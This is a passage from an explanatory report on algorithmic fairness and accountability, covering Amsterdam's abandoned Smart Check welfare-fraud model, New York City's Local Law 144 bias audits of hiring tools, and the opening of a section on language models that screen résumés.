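Some of the evidence from Hugging Face supports the critics. Among the 100 most downloaded models in Liang and colleagues' study, 89% of the completed limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not meant for production. A warning not to use a model for diagnosis may prevent harm, but a doctor cannot learn from it which patients the model gets wrong. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 cards that mentioned the European Union's AI Act. In 81% of them, the owner claimed to comply or stated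 who was responsible, often in a sentence or two, and some owners passed the responsibility to users. Most of these statements did not explain how anyone had complied, so readers could not check.

Yet outsiders have repeatedly used written records to find faults, including the mistake in ProPublica's published COMPAS dataset and the misleading cost label in the hospital algorithm.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe a smaller example, this one from a model card. The model's owner wrote that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply because the model had used less computing power than a threshold in the Act. The researchers pointed out that this threshold appears not in the Act's definition but only in non-binding guidance from the European Commission. They could catch the mistake because the owner had given a reason instead of writing only "not applicable".

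The criticism is therefore right about disclaimers but does not apply to all documentation. A record is useful to outsiders when it is specific enough for them to prove it wrong. A dataset, a formula and the sentence "we have not compared cost with measured health" are all that specific.

Somebody also has to read the record and be able to demand an answer. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only 15 discussions on Hugging Face in which users alleged a breach of the AI Act. One person started ten of them, other users reported that person for spam in three, and the owners hid two. A hospital considering the cost model has more power than a forum user because it can refuse to buy until the developer replaces "not tested" with a result.

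## Amsterdam's welfare model: an attempt to build a fair system from the start

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city left out protected attributes, chose a type of model that people can interpret, described it in a public register, and tested it for bias before using it on real applicants. Those tests found a bias against migrants, which the city's data scientists largely removed. But in a live pilot, the model's mistakes disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned the model.

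Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports that the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) discusses another national system, SyRI, which a Dutch court found in 2020 to violate human rights. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes an algorithm in Rotterdam that ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that scored applicants on their education, neighbourhood and sex, and on whether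 they had children.

### A readable model with fifteen inputs

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the applicant's home unannounced. An investigation can also delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

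Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and be right more often. Officials projected it would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

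The fifteen inputs included whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so a caseworker can see how much an applicant's assets or past addresses raised the score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Caseworkers could see why the model flagged an application, but to find out whether it made more mistakes about one group than another, the city needed to know how the flagged cases turned out.

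The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether staff had judged the case "investigation-worthy", a standard the city admitted was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI research group at the University of Amsterdam that the city says it consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model trained on their records could learn that this group commits more fraud.

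The city's data protection officer, Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes the human checks. One employee would decide whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on benefits.

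### The Participation Council's objections

Welfare recipients and their advocates advised on the project through the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 members. City staff presented the model to the council in the autumn of 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project.

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, summarises the council's reasons. Members thought it discriminatory to treat age as a sign of fraud, and the inputs at that stage included year of birth. They objected to the city processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control. Their letter put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3% and called the use of an algorithm "disproportionate". The model looked for errors as well as fraud, so 3% probably understates how many cases it could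 properly have flagged. But the figure does show how many people with nothing to hide the city would have to score to find each fraudster.

The city followed the council's advice about the inputs, removing age and reducing the number of variables, but not its advice about the project itself, and the council stopped taking part. Members of the elected city council learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, after the city had been working on it for years. Officials had planned to start the pilot that month.

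### The first test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. That month the city also published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for its developers, which warned that bias often arises because a model uses sensitive information such as age or sex. Smart Check used neither, but the analysts found a strong bias against migrants and a smaller one against men.

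Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
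| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures. The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate, since a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be wrong. The COMPAS measures conflicted in much the same way, again because base rates differed between groups.

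The base rates follow from the last two rows of the table, which count the same wrongly flagged people, first as a share of the whole group and then as a share of those not worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, dividing 17.68 by 43.88 shows that 40% were not worth investigating, so the base rate is 60%. The same calculation for Dutch applicants gives 53% and a base rate of 47%. These are the rates at which city staff considered people worth investigating, so they may partly reflect how suspicious staff were of each group.

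The gap was wider for applicants with a non-Western nationality, who were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

Lighthouse's reporters could test the model because the city cooperated unusually closely. It gave them the model and its code, but European data protection law prevented it from sharing individual applicants' records. So the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

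### Why the city chose the false positive share

City officials considered how a needless investigation affects a person and wanted to spread that burden evenly, so they decided that a fair model would have an equal false positive share in every group. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model's predictions rather than the model's effect on vulnerable groups.

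The measure is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to find out which flagged people were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged people were not worth investigating, and nobody investigates them.

But equal false positive shares do not protect innocent applicants equally. Suppose the city had brought the share to 15% in both groups. Only 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, and all the wrongful flags in that group would fall on them, so each would have a 37% chance of being flagged. A Dutch applicant in the same position would have a 28% chance. An innocent non-Dutch applicant could reasonably object to facing a higher risk of needless investigation because of other non-Dutch applicants' mistakes.

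### Reweighting the records

The data scientists knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could reduce the bias. They used reweighting, which makes some training records count for more than others without changing the inputs or the label. In a standard formula from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, a record's weight is the number of records with the same group and outcome that would be expected if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

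Suppose there are 1,000 past investigations, and half involve people with a non-Western nationality. Staff judged 60% of the non-Western cases and 40% of the Western cases worth investigating, or 50% overall. If nationality and outcome were unrelated, each of the four combinations of nationality and outcome would have 250 records.

| Type of record | Number | Weight | Number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
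| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250/300 = 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250/200 = 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250/200 = 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250/300 = 0.83 | 250 |

In training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.25 counts 1.25 times as much as one on a record with a weight of 1. The weights therefore make the model less likely to treat inputs that are more common among non-Western applicants as signs of a problem, even though nationality is not one of its inputs. Amsterdam adjusted the weights in these four directions:

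In testing, the method nearly equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants, and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes this claim and lists the algorithm as "out of use", but it omits the results of the pilot.

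Other gaps remained or grew. The team had corrected only for nationality, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting widened that gap. The city told the reporters that it had not checked whether applicants had children.

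Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model that treats migrants fairly on average could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes, and that these biases would be hard to detect. Five yes-or-no traits produce 32 combinations, so even if the nearly 1,600 applications in the later pilot had been spread evenly, each combination would have had only about 50.

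Reweighting can also harm a group while appearing to improve fairness. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,000 datasets with a medical condition in mind. When the condition was more common in a minority group, the model missed 36.8% of that group's cases after reweighting, up from 30.7%. About three-quarters of the apparent gain in equality came from this increase, while overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. With one type of model, a decision tree, the two groups' miss rates were almost equal until reweighting created a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction.

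A missed illness is bad for a patient, whereas a welfare applicant may be glad to escape an investigation. But a missed error can turn into a debt later, which the city said it wanted to prevent. Whether reweighting is a good idea also depends on whether the records were accurate, which Amsterdam did not know. Ionescu and colleagues assumed they were, but if caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, the weights would partly undo a real injustice.

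### The 2023 pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test.

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The sources also disagree about how the pilot worked. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human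 reviewed the same applications. If there was no human review, any claim about which performed better compares the pilot with caseworkers' results from another period.

### Could the reversal be chance?

A pilot of this size can produce a 22% gap by chance. Suppose it included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 15% of such pilots. If it had wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the percentage gap would be about the same, but chance would produce one at least that large less than 4% of the time. The strength of the evidence for bias depends on both the percentage gap and the number of people wrongly flagged.

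Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for eight characteristics, including sex, citizenship, parenthood and three age limits. With eight independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about one in three. The characteristics overlap, so the real figure is probably lower, but an isolated gap in one small pilot is still weak evidence of bias. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the first test, where the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western applicants.

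On openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls its bias analysis inconclusive. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. This seems a fairer reading than a firm claim that the bias had reversed direction. A longer pilot might have settled the matter, but it would have exposed more people to investigation by a model that might be biased against them.

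### The threshold and the training records

The increase in flags is easier to explain, because staff had considered more than half of the people in the training records worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on those records will give scores that are too high for the people caseworkers normally see.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was one of them. The odds are 56 to 44, or 1.27. If only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, multiplying those odds by 7/93 gives 0.096, or a chance of about 9%. The city would have thought that people just above the threshold were more likely than not to need investigation, when fewer than one in ten did. The 7% is only a stand-in, since nobody knows how many of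 the people caseworkers passed over deserved a closer look.

Lighthouse Reports considers the threshold easy to fix, because the city could have raised it. The uneven errors would have been harder to fix. All the training records came from people whom staff had chosen to investigate, so they contained no information about applicants who had never aroused suspicion. Weights that balanced the groups in those records might not balance them among ordinary applicants, a problem Friedman and Nissenbaum would call emergent bias.

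This could explain the reversal by nationality, but the reversal by sex is harder to explain. Reweighting barely changed the gap between men and women in the tests, so the weights alone cannot explain why the gap later reversed. The pilot's applicants may have been different, or the result may have been chance. Investigators' judgment may also have affected the result, since they decided which flags were wrong. If they were quicker to clear women and Dutch applicants, those groups would appear to be wrongly flagged more often even if the model treated everyone alike. Audits of court risk scores have the same problem when they rely on arrest records.

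The city could get better records by investigating a random sample of applicants, but this would at first add many of the needless investigations it wants to prevent. If the Participation Council was right that 3% of applications are fraudulent, a sample of 1,000 would include about 970 people who had committed no fraud.

### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the search for fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, arguing that when groups have different base rates, reducing the gap in false positive rates will invariably widen the gap in false discovery rates, in the share of people flagged, or in both. The gap in false discovery rates did widen in Amsterdam, but this was not mathematically inevitable. The impossibility results described in the section on court risk scores rule out equality on all the measures at once, but they still allow several gaps to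 narrow together.

Suppose the city finds information that makes its predictions much more accurate, and uses a new model to assess 1,000 non-Dutch and 1,000 Dutch applicants. At the base rates from the first test, 600 of the non-Dutch applicants and 470 of the Dutch applicants are worth investigating. The model correctly flags 480 non-Dutch applicants and wrongly flags 80. It correctly flags 376 Dutch applicants and wrongly flags 90.

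| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, in percentage points | First test | Imaginary better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 9.4 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.0 |

All four gaps are smaller, although the base rates have not changed. The trade-off that Lighthouse observed is typical when developers redistribute a model's errors without making it more accurate. A city that sees this as whack-a-mole may conclude that further work is pointless, but the table suggests looking for better information. It does not show whether such information about welfare applicants exists or whether the city should collect it.

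### The case against building such models

In early November 2023, de Zwart formally advised the city to stop using Smart Check. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubted that a city should use AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants. In an interview, he suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

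Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues for a complete ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration control. Amnesty uses the term to mean calculating how likely people are to break a rule and then subjecting those with high scores to extra scrutiny. It holds that biases in data about people "can never be completely eliminated by technical means", because they come from the society that produced the data. It also argues that even perfect data would not help if the system's goal directs scrutiny at marginalised people. Amnesty found little published evidence that such systems work.

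The point about bias is probably true, but it cannot justify a ban on its own, because nobody can fully remove bias from caseworkers either. Amnesty's objection to the method itself is stronger. A risk score flags applicants because they resemble people who made mistakes in the past, not because their own conduct indicates fraud. A caseworker who notices that a bank statement contradicts an application form has a reason specific to that applicant, who can respond to it. An applicant with a high score can do little about having had several addresses. This objection would apply to Smart Check even if its errors had fallen equally on every group, and it would also apply to a caseworker who acts on a hunch about a type of person.

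Other critics would allow such models within limits. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited algorithms for government ministries, accepts profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without the use of protected characteristics such as sex. Smart Check did not use protected characteristics, which suggests that excluding them guarantees little.

Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought all the testing had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. She and a colleague also discussed what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to talk to people in person. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

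### Returning to the caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Bodaar, who had also worked on the project, later ruled out any further use of AI to assess welfare applicants.

The decision returned the work to caseworkers. The city had measured their errors as a baseline for the model, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping the pilot meant choosing a process that had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, and pointed out that nobody had tried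 to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

One reason to hold a model to a higher standard than caseworkers is that it applies the same mistake to every application, while different caseworkers may make different mistakes that partly cancel out. A model can also make a doubtful suspicion look like a measurement, and Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients with their cases, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". But these concerns don't justify leaving the existing process alone. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, opposed Smart Check from the start and also thought that the caseworkers discriminated. The city has several times postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare process.

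## New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools

Amsterdam's officials chose to test their welfare model for bias, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires such tests for some hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that rely on certain automated tools have had to get a bias audit every year and post the results online. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Few employers have posted an audit. The calculation required for tools that score candidates can also give a perfect result to a tool that heavily favours one group.

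### What employers have to do

The city enacted the law in 2021. It covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to turn information about a candidate into a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. The law applies only if the output "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits "substantially assists or replaces" to cases where employers rely only on the output, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, including those people reach.

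The law applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score and 30% each on an interview and a work sample. It does not apply if the employer gives all three equal weight, even though the tool is the same and may be just as biased.

The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to build, sell or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial stake in either. The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, including the audit's date, data source and results for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and explain how to request another selection process, though it does not have to offer one. In a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health, which had received 368,536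 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, objected that the ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day for one violation.

### Calculating an impact ratio

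An auditor normally starts with records of how the tool treated real candidates, and groups the candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity. Each group's selection rate is the number of people the tool selected divided by the number who applied. A candidate can count as selected just by moving on to the next stage. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. A ratio of 1.0 means that the group was selected at the same rate as the most selected group.

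The auditor does this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. DCWP illustrates the method with an imaginary résumé-screening tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
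| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Men and women do almost equally well overall, but Black men do worse than Black women, which the separate results for sex and race would not show. The last row depends on only 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

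### The four-fifths rule

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that federal hiring guidelines tell enforcement agencies to treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, another name for disparate impact. That corresponds to an impact ratio below 0.8. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb". An employer with a lower ratio may be able to justify its tool, and one with a higher ratio can still lose a discrimination case.

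The imaginary hiring model that used postcodes invited 52 of 100 applicants from one group and 32 of 100 from the other. Its impact ratio is 32/52, or 0.62, well below the benchmark. A New York audit would have exposed the gap even though the model ignored race, but it would not have identified postcodes as the cause. Illinois addresses that cause directly by prohibiting employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, a rule in force since January 2026, according to WLF's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

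Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes that figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Publishing the results was meant to push employers towards fairer tools and let candidates avoid the worst ones.

### A perfect ratio and an unequal shortlist

Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide how high a score is high enough. For these tools the auditor finds the median score of all candidates and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above it:

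Impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, 100 from each of two groups, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median score | 50 | 50 | 50% / 50% = 1.0 |
| Among the top 20 | 16 | 4 | 4% / 16% = 0.25 |

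Most of group B's better candidates scored only a little above the median, while group A had most of the highest scores. The employer could truthfully post a ratio of 1.0 even though group A's candidates were four times as likely as group B's to get an interview. The median is a poor guide whenever jobs are scarce. NYU Langone had about 29 applications for every position, so it could not have hired most of the people above the median.

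Holistic AI, a company that sells bias audits, warned the city in January 2023 that certain patterns of scores could make the measure misleading. In *Local Law 144*, its researchers Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) then looked for this problem in the scores that ten models had given to 77,460 candidates at a recruitment company, which passed anyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. They compared the impact ratios at that cut-off with those at the median, for sex and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of these, a group fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. A fourth comparison showed the reverse, with a ratio just under 0.8 at the median and 0.91 at the cut-off.

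These differences are much smaller than the one in the table, but a cut-off of 50 out of 100 is not especially strict. Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over every possible cut-off, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it is at least 0.8. If the employer has a fixed cut-off, they recommend testing that one. A common measure makes it easier to compare tools whose buyers set different cut-offs, but an auditor could report the ratio at both the median and the employer's cut-off.

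### People missing from the calculation

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's résumé example, the auditor could omit three of the combined groups, including the only one with a ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company Eticas sells auditing software, argue in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the city should abolish the exemption because it excludes people the law was meant to protect. One decision can move a small group's ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, which is a reason for the exemption. But the auditor must still publish an excluded group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can work out the ratio and judge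 how much it means.

A bigger problem is that employers do not know the race or sex of some candidates. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% of them lacked this information for some candidates. In several audits, candidates with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

DCWP's example leaves out 250 people for this reason. Suppose all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all. The selection rate for Black applicants would fall from 44% to 27% (170 of 640), and their impact ratio from 0.84 to 0.51. If the tool had selected all 250, their rate would be 66%, higher than any other group's. Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing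 candidates had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

Some employers took their lack of data as evidence of fairness. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who work with the law. One described clients who did not record ethnicity or sex because these are sensitive, and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Other auditors described guessing candidates' race from their names, which the city's rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed half its candidates were women.

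The audit also doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about bias in an algorithmic hiring tool, which had automatically rejected older applicants.

### Results from other employers

An employer can rely on an audit based on other employers' data if it has never used the tool or if it gives the auditor its own records. Suppose two employers use the same tool and pool their data, and each has equal numbers of candidates from groups A and B. The larger employer has 9,000 candidates, and the tool selects 40% of group A and 38% of group B. The smaller employer has 1,000 candidates and a stricter cut-off, and the tool selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.50. In the pooled data, the tool selects 2,000 of 5,000 people from group A and 1,810 of 5,000 from group B, so both employers can post a ratio of 0.91.

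Readers of an audit posted by an employer usually cannot tell how much of the data came from that employer. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical results in different employers' posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue. They suspect this may be because the audits used data pooled from several employers.

Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, as they did in 16% of the audit reports. One auditor generated the candidates' scores with a random-number function. An auditor can use such scores to check that the spreadsheet works, but not to learn how the tool treats people.

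### The auditor's position

The employer hires and pays the auditor, but the data often belong to the vendor that built the tool, which has no duties under the law. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over records and that non-disclosure agreements were an obstacle. The rules also give little guidance on which records to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

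The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, but several of these auditors also advised their clients. One argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. In some early audits, another department of the same employer did the work and considered itself independent. This seems to conflict with the city's rule, which disqualifies anyone who works for the employer.

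Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that the regulator pick a small random sample of audited tools and run them itself, with the developer and the auditor present. The city would not have to repeat every audit, and an auditor who had chosen favourable records would risk being caught.

### Who has posted an audit

For a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other kinds of employer may behave differently.

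These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without an audit may use no automated tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't "substantially assist" hiring decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a violation from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

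The audits that employers posted were mostly favourable, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But some auditors thought that many or even most tools on the market fall below that level, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with a low ratio has reason not to publish, because the figure could help a rejected candidate sue, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if employers had.

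Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits in their larger collection. This figure is not directly comparable with Wright and colleagues' result, which counts ratios rather than audits. DCWP's résumé example contains 23 ratios, and if low ratios occurred at random at the rate Wright and colleagues found, about four in ten audits of that size would contain at least one. A minority group had done worse than White candidates in only 41% of the sets of results with low ratios. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition, so some auditors had evidently used the wrong comparison group.

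### The city's enforcement

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and in June 2025 its commissioner told the city council that it had received few. Mayuga (2025) said in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the work when the law passed.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, gave another reason for the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and that 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they checked the same companies. They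 called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". A working helpline would solve only part of the problem, because a candidate who suspects a tool would still struggle to complain without knowing whether the employer is covered.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a much more assertive department. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring tools they use before the department asks. But much of the department's early work under Levine has been on other matters, such as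 pricing and subscriptions, and in August WLF still described enforcement of Local Law 144 as quiet.

### Is a weak audit better than none?

One objection to the law is that a weak audit can make a hiring tool seem fair without good evidence that it is. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not report numbers of applicants. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of most candidates, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

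The impact ratio is also weaker evidence than these claims suggest. A tool that picks candidates at random will have impact ratios close to 1.0 if the groups are large enough, but it is useless for finding good employees. The ratio also can't show whether a tool would treat two equally qualified people alike. An auditor could test that by changing only the name on a résumé and running the tool again, as researchers have done with language models, but the city does not require this test.

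Defenders of the law regard it as a first attempt. One of the auditors compared it to the first pancake, which is usually awful but makes the later ones better. Others said the law had prompted clients to think about the effects of their tools for the first time. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers have stopped using the tools in the city. The public record is thin, but it also allowed Gerchick and colleagues to find the random scores and the impossible ratios.

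So far the published audits have been more useful to researchers than to job seekers. Even the trained students in Wright and colleagues' study found the audits hard to locate, and none of the audits contained enough explanation to help a candidate decide whether to apply. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the evidence of any change. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to a public archive. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks candidates, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give the score. Extending the law seems more important, because outsiders cannot tell which employers are missing from an archive unless they know which ones are required to publish audits.

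Neither change would help a candidate compare the tool with the people who would otherwise read the résumé. A member of the public complained to DCWP in 2023 that recruiters glance at a résumé for ten seconds, decide by instinct and keep no record of their reasons. Local Law 144 does not require audits of recruiters, so an employer that gives up its tool no longer has to publish anything. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether discrimination then rises or falls.

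## Language models that screen résumés

A New York City audit shows how many people from each group a hiring tool selects, but not whether the tool would treat the same person differently if they had a different name. A paired test checks this by changing one detail of an application and comparing the results. Economists used this method to study employers, and researchers now use it to test the language models that companies and individual recruiters use to read résumés. In several recent tests, models that had to accept or reject candidates slightly favoured Black and female candidates. But the results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, and a model with no measurable bias may still be unable to tell which candidate is better.

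### From employers to models

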